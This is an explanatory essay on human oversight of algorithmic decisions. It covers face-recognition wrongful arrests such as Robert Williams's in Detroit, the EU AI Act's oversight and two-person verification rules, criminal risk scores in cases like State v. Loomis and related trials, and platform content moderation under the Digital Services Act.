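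A benefits officer can accept a doctor's report without studying medicine. This suggests that the official's duty does not require understanding the mathematics behind a score, but does require enough information to judge how far to rely on it. A score arguably still differs from a doctor's report, because a doctor gives reasons and can answer questions, while a score of 19 comes with no reasons and nobody to question.

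Courts also give public bodies a lot of freedom to decide how much to find out. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A claimant would therefore struggle to win just by showing that an official could have learned more about a tool. The claim would be stronger if the public body had never tested the tool on its own cases, or had ignored a known fault.

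The public body could test the tool once, repeat the test when the software or the population changes, and give staff a page explaining what the score means and where it tends to be wrong, so that each official would not have to investigate the tool separately. The official would still have to consider whether any of those weaknesses applied to the claimant. If the claimant went to court, that page and the official's notes would be evidence of what the official knew at the time.

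## Police face recognition and the EU duty of human oversight

Police officers who act on a face search need to know what its result means, just as welfare officials do with a score, and they usually get it second-hand. The search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. As King (2024) explains in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, the software compares this image with a large store of mugshots, driving-licence photos and similar pictures, often millions of them. It then lists the most similar-looking people in order. An analyst reviews the list and may choose one candidate, whom police call an investigative lead. A detective looks for other evidence about that person and may ask for a warrant, and other officers make the arrest.

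Somebody has to act at each step before the next can begin, so people are in the loop throughout, but the list they start from may not include the culprit. The software that Michigan's state police use returns either 243 candidates or none, so nearly every face on a list belongs to someone innocent, and all of them do if the database has no photo of the culprit. Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, estimated that the software would name the wrong person 96% of the time if police relied on it alone.

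### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. This was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face-recognition match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped to represent him. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his account. The ACLU (2023) also published sworn testimony in which the examiner who ran the search described her part.

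On October 2, 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The cameras filmed him from above in poor light, and a baseball cap shaded his face. Five months later a detective sent stills to the police department's analysts, who forwarded them to the state police.

The examiner cropped one still and ran it through three algorithms. Two returned 243 candidates each, and the third, which searched the FBI's photos, returned none. An old driving-licence photo of Williams was ninth on one list, and he did not appear on the other. The examiner knew this but did not act on it, and no protocol required her to. She compared facial features such as the nostrils, lips and ears, and chose Williams. She then emailed her report, without the lists or her notes on the comparison, to a second reviewer, her supervisor's supervisor, who agreed with it.

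The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. It left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and the detective who took over the case did not ask for them. A shop assistant had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective failed to arrange a line-up with anyone who had been in the shop. Instead he showed six photos to a security consultant who had only watched the video. She already knew that the software had found a match, and she held a still from the video while she chose Williams.

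The detective asked for a warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition had produced a "hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams, without mentioning that she had not witnessed the crime. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved it without receiving the video.

Officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in jail. When two investigators showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in the picture. They had no authority to release him, so he waited about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

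Each person had a reason to think someone else had done the real checking. The examiner meant her lead as a starting point for the police. The detective had a lead that two specialists had approved, the consultant knew about the match, and the last three officials had only the detective's summary. Detroit had stopped using face recognition for non-violent thefts by the time of the arrest, but nobody reviewed the outstanding warrant.

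In *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant*, Tarrant (2023) faults the department as well as the detective. Tarrant, a former assistant police chief whom Williams's lawyers hired, found that Detroit had not trained its new detectives in line-ups, warrant requests or the limits of face recognition. He thinks the detective should have interviewed Williams before seeking an arrest. Williams could then have explained that he was driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft. The detective testified that he still considered his actions appropriate.

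Williams is Black, and the complaint argues that this made a false match more likely. It cites a 2019 test by the American standards agency NIST, in which false matches were most common among people from West and East Africa and East Asia. That test used good photos, so it doesn't measure how the software performs on a dark still. One case also can't show whether race caused this error.

### Why a line-up adds so little

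A line-up seems like independent evidence, but the search has already picked someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, the witness's choice raises the probability of guilt to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%.

Now suppose the innocent suspect would be a lookalike whom software found among millions of faces, and the witness would pick such a person 60% of the time. The same choice then raises the probability only to

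0.80 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 57%.

These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever police find a suspect by appearance and then check the result by appearance. Checking it against phone records or fingerprints avoids this problem.

Detroit accepted this point when it settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, without admitting liability. The other terms are in an agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

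- Police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on the basis of a face-recognition lead and a line-up alone. They need further independent and reliable evidence.
- They may not hold a line-up based on a lead unless they first have an independent reason to suspect the person.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, and police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and the most serious home invasions.
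- The examiners' paperwork must describe any weaknesses in the probe image, give the date of the matching photo and state how many other photos of the same person are in the database.
- The department must audit arrests and warrants that followed a lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028, and the department cannot weaken these protections during that time. The rule on other photos addresses what happened to Williams, whose newer licence photo did not come up as a likely match.

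Not all American courts require as much. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested over a carjacking. Police had run video through face recognition and put her photo in a line-up, where the victim identified her. According to Michigan Public (2025), the judge found her arrest troubling but held that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

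In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied only on a face recognition match. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The two rulings suggest that police need some corroboration, but that a line-up may be enough even when the software picked out the suspect.

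Written warnings have not solved the problem. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most known cases police had been warned that a match was only a lead, and arrested an innocent person anyway. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen such arrests in recent years. In another case, McConvey's (2026) *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* reports that the woman was jailed for six months and that her suit alleges North Dakota police treated a match as probable cause. These cases show how the checks fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person or how many wrongful arrests never became public.

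### Live face recognition

Live face recognition leaves much less time for checking. Cameras scan people in a street, and software compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If it finds a match, it alerts nearby officers, who have seconds to compare two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. The officers are in the loop because the person walks on unless they act.

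Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six face recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police for a report published in 2019. They counted 42 usable matches. Officers judged 16 not credible and tried to stop the people in the other 26, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched. Even if all 16 rejected matches were false, the officers caught only 16 of 30 known errors.

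The alerts have since become far more accurate. By the force's own count, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. The force made 962 arrests as a result. It gives its false alert rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. About 0.5% of alerts were false, which matters more to an officer deciding whether to trust one. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is a reason for concern, though ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups.

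False alerts are so rare that officers can hardly reduce the total number of errors. By the earlier formula for useful review, an officer who caught 90% of the false alerts would reduce errors overall only if they dismissed fewer than one in 200 correct alerts. The officer's judgement may still be useful, because stopping an innocent person and missing a wanted one are different harms. A brief conversation can also settle a doubtful match before anyone makes an arrest.

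### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The EU's AI Act addresses some of these failures through Article 14, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include remote biometric identification systems, which identify people from their faces or other physical features, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Passport gates that only check whether a traveller matches their passport do not count.

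Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a detective treating a lead as proof. Article 14(3) requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

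The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In a face search |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that a dark image makes errors likelier, and that a list may not contain the culprit |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that even a wrong candidate will look like the culprit |
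| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Read the score as the similarity of two pictures, not the probability of guilt |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Return no lead at all |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt a live search that keeps producing false alerts |

Clause (b) requires less than it seems to, because people can be aware of automation bias and still have it. Clause (d) is stronger, since it covers the decision not to run a search. The examiner in Michigan could have rejected the still as too poor to search, which would have protected Williams better than any later check.

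Article 26 puts the practical duties on the deployer, here the police force. The force must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The two articles depend on each other because an analyst needs both the training to judge a list of possible matches and software that shows the scores and allows an override.

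When police search recorded images for a particular suspect, Article 26 also requires authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative body whose decisions bind the police. They don't need it for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime, an exception that would cover a search like the one in Detroit. In either case, police may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the output alone. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited police from using face recognition live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or suspects in certain serious crimes.

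Baum and Laux point out that Article 14 requires a different kind of human involvement from Article 22 of the GDPR. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, while Article 14 requires an overseer who can intervene effectively. An analyst who signs every lead might therefore satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14.

### Two people for each identification

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) adds a requirement that puts people in the loop. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

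The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false candidates. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%.

If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and agrees with it nine times out of ten, 18% of wrong candidates get through. Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they see the same two pictures. If half of the mistakes involve lookalikes close enough to fool anyone, at least 10% of wrong candidates get through. The rule also rejects more correct candidates. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, both confirm only 81%.

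In 2024, the philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions, which Faas and colleagues summarise. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the means to intervene, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it. The overseer also needs self-control, which someone who is exhausted or drunk lacks, and fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly.

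The two-person rule is strongest on causal power, because either reviewer can block action by refusing to confirm the identification. But the reviewers have power only over the identification. The investigators who recognised the mistake about Williams knew enough to correct it and presumably wanted to, but they could not release him.

The rule requires reviewers to have competence and training but does not specify what they must see. In Michigan, two trained people had approved the lead, but the second had seen only the first one's report. A lenient court might find that this satisfied Article 14(5). Under a better procedure, the second reviewer would see the full list of candidates, without the first reviewer's choice marked, and could pick a match or answer "none". A disagreement between the two reviewers would then reveal a doubtful match.

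The two-person rule doesn't improve reviewers' self-control. Two analysts at the end of a long shift can still satisfy it, though Article 26's duty to support overseers might help. The rule could also weaken their motivation, because each reviewer may count on the other to be careful. Rank can make this worse, since a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a superior. According to the act's preamble, it can be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log might record that the second reviewer took three seconds, but not whether anyone compared the faces. A police force could check this by occasionally slipping in candidate matches it knows are wrong.

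The rule also has a large exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but it applies only where an EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. The case for an exception is reasonable in live searches, where a missing child might be out of sight before a second officer has looked at the screen. It is much weaker for recorded images. Detroit's police had over a year between the theft and the arrest, and a second careful comparison would have taken minutes.

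### When the duties start

These duties should have applied from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment came into force on July 27. As Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, sets out, the new dates depend on the type of system:

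- **December 2, 2027** for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that Annex I covers through EU product-safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

The original act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless a system's design changed significantly. A police force with older software may therefore have longer to comply than the main deadline allows.

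Adding a person may not free a provider from the duties. Under Article 6(3), a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only prepares material for a decision and does not materially influence the result. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification and took comments until June 23, 2026. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, under the draft guidelines putting a person between the system and the decision does not take it out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

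This prevents the most obvious evasion, such as requiring an analyst to forward whichever candidate is first on the list. A system can still be high-risk even if someone can overturn its output. The examiner in Michigan was free to reject every candidate, but the software had still determined which faces she looked at. Regulators will also find it hard to check whether a person can really overturn a result because, as Bauer notes, they can observe procedures, such as who received training, but not the ability itself.

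### Separate rules for police data

Police work on crime falls under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 rather than the GDPR. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Consent is not enough, since few suspects could freely refuse. If the decision uses sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, the law must also provide suitable safeguards. Profiling that discriminates on the basis of such data is always unlawful.

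Article 11 would probably not have helped Williams. At least seven people took part between the search and the warrant, and the article would have applied only if a court found that none of them was meaningfully involved.

The EU's Court of Justice set a more demanding standard on June 21, 2022, in a case about air passengers (*Ligue des droits humains*, C-817/19). Under a separate directive, airlines send booking data to a national police unit, which compares it with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive already required a person to review each match before the unit passed it to other authorities. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 these reviews had found at least five out of six matches to be wrong.

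The Court ruled that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a matched passenger may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check that the match is not discriminatory. If they find no reasonable grounds for suspicion, they may not pass the match on, and if they disagree with the software's result, their conclusion takes priority. The Court also barred self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human review, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had picked a passenger.

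These requirements come closer to the four conditions than the two-person rule does. They specify the question reviewers must answer and give the answer legal force, but they don't guarantee reviewers enough time. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner thought officers would be very unlikely to ignore a lead from a passenger-data system, partly because police use the resulting searches to calibrate the system. This view is based on conversations with people who knew the field, and it predates the judgment.

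The review that the Court described takes longer than 12 seconds. But airlines send the data before departure, so the police unit can usually examine a match while the passenger is still in the air. The guard at the desk then receives a name that someone has already checked, and has to rely on that check, much as the detective in Detroit relied on the examiner's.

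## Risk scores in criminal courts

A judge who reads a risk score relies on other people's work, as a border guard does with a passenger match, but has full authority to disregard the score. American judges use these scores at two main points. Soon after an arrest, a pretrial score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released, and a judge decides whether to release the defendant or demand cash bail. After a conviction, a sentencing score estimates how likely the offender is to commit another crime, and a judge can consider it when deciding the sentence.

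Dozens of American jurisdictions use a pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). As Imai, Shin and colleagues explain in *Triage Score* (2026), it uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for committing a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A formula that reflects local circumstances and values then turns these into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. The judge sees the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation.

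These tools are moderately accurate. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that six pretrial tools had an "area under the curve" between 0.64 and 0.73. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random defendant who later gets into trouble than to a random one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Researchers usually count new arrests or convictions, which miss undetected crimes and partly reflect where the police patrol.

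### State v. Loomis

The leading case on sentencing scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with results from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS rated his risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime on a scale of one to ten, and all three scores were high.

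The background report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he couldn't check the score. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report and argue that the score was wrong. This answer is weak because confirming that he had twelve earlier arrests would not show him whether the formula gave arrests too much weight. Nine years later, the EU's Court of Justice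 required more of credit agencies in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, because its workings were secret. The court held that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in choosing the sentence.

His remaining argument was that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS describes groups. Someone who has never been violent can score high for violence because they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have a history of breaking the terms of supervision. The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score might be unlawful, but it allowed judges to use the score because they were free to depart from it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with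 such tools in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges may consider it when deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but it can't be the determining factor, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence.

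These limits are difficult to apply. A judge may use the score to decide whether someone can be supervised safely in the community but not to decide whether to imprison them, yet a judge who finds supervision unsafe will usually choose prison. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court can hardly tell which a judge did, since the judge can list the same other reasons either way. Loomis's judge said later that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, and the court accepted this, though any judge can say so and few defendants could disprove it.

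### The required warnings

The court also required background reports that include COMPAS scores to set out these limits and five cautions:

- Northpointe's secrecy hides how the tool weighs different factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
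- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Loomis's judge had not seen these cautions, but the court upheld the sentence because the score had carried little or no weight.

The cautions don't tell judges what to do. A judge who learns that a score of eight may be too high for a Black defendant doesn't know whether to read it as a seven or a four. Justice Abrahamson would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She admitted that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief, then asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers.

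In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies, including court cases about risk scores, and argued that most research shows people can't reliably do what such policies require. Green concluded that the policies create a "false sense of security" and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. Green would instead require an agency to publish evidence that a tool and its human oversight work, and to get public approval before using it. This argument draws on research into how people use algorithms generally, not on a test of Wisconsin's warnings. But a face-recognition report led to Robert Williams's arrest even though it also carried a warning, in capital letters.

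### People and judges who receive scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen gave some participants an algorithm's risk estimates and had others make predictions without them. Participants who saw the estimates predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. This is the usual pattern in experiments that combine people with more accurate software. The estimates reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but affected the two groups differently when defendants were high-risk. In another 2019 experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

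Participants in such experiments typically earn a bonus for accurate predictions, so a mistake costs them some money at most, while a judge may end up in the newspapers if someone they release commits a murder. Kentucky offers evidence on how this affects judges. From June 2011, a new law required bail judges there to consider a risk score that many of them already used. It also recommended against cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. The scores were calculated as before, but defendants just below the high-risk cut-off now came with a recommendation for leniency, while those just above it did not.

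After the change, judges spared low- and moderate-risk defendants cash bail about 50% more often. Part of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors. Judges can't have learned much from the scores of these defendants, who were obviously low-risk.

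Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge because, if a defendant released on official advice commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation, though judges may also have treated the recommendation as a statement of state policy. Either way, whoever sets the cut-off strongly influences cases that the judge formally decides alone.

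One argument for common recommendations is that they make decisions more consistent. A study by Megan Stevenson, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), found that before the Kentucky law, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely to be detained than urban and suburban defendants. But a recommendation's influence may not last. The same article describes research in Virginia, where judges first changed their sentences in response to a risk tool and later relied on it less.

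### The outcomes nobody observes

It is much harder to find out whether scores lead to better decisions. Suppose a judge detains 30 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 released are arrested again. The court's records would look the same whether the judge had detained the 30 most dangerous people or 30 harmless ones, because nobody knows what those 30 would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

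Researchers could assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, but the judge may have detained someone for a reason the score doesn't include, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Another approach relies on the fact that some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and their behaviour suggests what the strict judge's detainees would have done. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach in a 2018 study of New York bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. They found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

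### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) introduced the first randomised trial of risk scores with real judges, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge, who received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random selection of cases, chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved.

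Random selection solves part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. On average, each group contains the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Call this unknown number *N*. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of them without the score and to 620 of them with it, the needless bail decisions number

*N* − 600 without the score and *N* − 620 with it.

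The score has therefore prevented 20 needless bail decisions, whatever *N* is. The trial can show whether the score changed the number of mistakes the judge made, but not the total number. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen a score, so the score could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the score did not decide any cases. When both favour bail, they make the same mistakes, which cancel out in the comparison. In the group without scores, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and the records show how they behaved. The judge also imposed bail on 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and it is unknown how they would have behaved with one. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the score could have had,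 used the other group's outcomes to narrow this range, and drew a conclusion only where the whole range supported it.

| Who decides | Cases with cash bail | Agreement with the PSA | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 25.2% | 69.9% | – |
| Judge with the score | 25.6% | 75.5% | No clear change from the judge alone |
| Score alone | 35.9% | 100% | More needless bail than the judge alone |

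The score made the judge somewhat more likely to follow its recommendation, but it did not improve the judge's decisions or clearly improve the judge's choices about when to override it. Following the score alone would have meant imposing needless bail more often than the judge did, particularly on non-white defendants, without clearly preventing more misconduct. Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

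Part of the score's poor result may come from its cut-off. A county that recommends bail for 36% of defendants will impose more needless bail than a judge who requires it for 25%, even if the two rank defendants equally well. The comparison therefore tests the county's recommendation rather than how well the PSA predicts.

The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found was to show the judge the score only when it indicated high risk on all three measures. That would have reduced mistakes about new crime by only about one percentage point. They call their results interim because they cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. Results from a single county also can't settle the question for the rest of the country.

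### A harsher court in Utah

Results from a larger trial of the same tool appeared in June 2026. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges made their first decision from written files without seeing the defendant. In this trial, the judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the score and 23.6% when they did. Even with the score, they imposed bail against its recommendation in 46.1% of all cases.

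Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to its harms, the better the decisions made with the score looked. They also point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen without bail. Two defendants may both have a 40% risk of a new arrest, but bail might keep one from being arrested again and make no difference to the other. The score doesn't show a judge who wants to prevent crime which defendant bail would affect.

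To estimate the missing outcomes, Imai and colleagues assumed that the files, including the police officer's account of the arrest, contained everything that influenced the judges. They could then compare people who got bail with similar people who didn't. This assumption is easier to believe in a court where judges decide from the file alone. The Dane County comparisons did not need it.

### A mistake or a different judgement

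Judges in all these studies often departed from the score, which they can do because they disagree with its prediction or because they have aims besides preventing reoffending. Suppose a 19-year-old burglar has a high risk score and the judge gives him probation. If the judge thinks the score overstates his risk, the judge is making a competing prediction, and outcomes across many such cases can show whether the judge predicts better or worse than the tool. But if the judge agrees that the risk is high and thinks a teenager deserves less punishment, a new burglary would not prove the sentence wrong. Researchers who look only at reoffending leave out whatever else the judge was trying to achieve, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the "omitted payoff" problem.

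The law partly determines which interpretation is more plausible. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted, sentencing also serves to punish and deter, and COMPAS measures neither. Bail judges often have a narrower task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges may consider only facts that bear on the risk of missed court dates or new arrests, so most of their overrides should reflect their own predictions of those risks.

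A bail judge may still depart from a recommendation just to release more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They used the random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants.

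The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court could not find its best judges by counting overrides. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

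A judge's departure from a risk tool's recommendation at sentencing can be defensible or troubling, depending on the reason. In Virginia, judges tended to be more lenient than the tool recommended toward some defendants because of their age, marital status or employment, and gave Black defendants longer sentences. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, strictly following the tool would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. It would also have lengthened young people's sentences relative to others', according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Leniency toward young people may reflect a considered view that they are less to blame, but no legitimate purpose of sentencing explains the longer sentences for Black defendants.

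Some decisions by judges look like mistakes because the records are poor. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions could not be explained by any simple rule fitted to that magistrate's other cases. The researchers read the files for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a data error, charges from outside the county, or details missing from the database. This suggests that magistrates usually have reasons for such decisions, but it does not show that the reasons are good.

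The magistrates' usual rules also differed widely. Two magistrates with similar cases reached the same result about 55% of the time, while a single magistrate did so 76% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A defendant's age may affect both risk and blame, so the data can't show whether that pair disagreed about what young people would do or about how to treat them. If judges had to record whether they departed from a score because of a prediction or a view about treatment, researchers could check the predictions against what happened, and appeal courts could review the decisions about treatment.

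## Online content moderation: machines first, people on appeal

On large online platforms, software usually removes a post or suspends an account first, and often a person looks at the case only if someone complains. In bail cases, by contrast, a judge decides before the defendant is released or jailed.

### From upload to outside review

Suppose a student in Vilnius uploads a video that criticises an armed group and includes 20 seconds of a broadcaster's footage of the group. Before the video appears, the platform's software may compare it with digital fingerprints of known files, such as copyrighted recordings or terrorist propaganda, and a match can block it at once. YouTube's Content ID makes these comparisons for copyright holders, who supply the reference files.

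If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the video is to break the platform's rules. The software may then remove it, leave it up or send it to a queue for human moderators, much as a bank's model defers doubtful applications to a clerk. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moves posts up the queue if they seem especially harmful, are spreading fast or probably break a rule. Meta also trains its software on its moderators' decisions. Other users can also report the video, and a person or a program may assess their reports.

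People often still make the final decision after software has filtered and sorted the posts, according to *Human in the Loop*, a Humboldt Institute (HIIG) project. Reviewers don't always agree. In 2023, Meta's software flagged a video of a Pakistani politician 45 times. He had told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be hanged. One reviewer found that the video broke the rules on incitement, another found that it didn't, and policy experts left it up. Meta then referred the case to its Oversight Board, a panel it created for hard cases, which agreed with the experts.

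In the EU, the Digital Services Act (final text from the Council of the EU) requires the platform to tell the student why it restricted her video and whether it used software to find the video or make the decision. She has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. She can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the case is highly complex. This costs her little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if she wins. The outside body can't force the platform to restore the video. Only a court can, and she can go to court at any stage.

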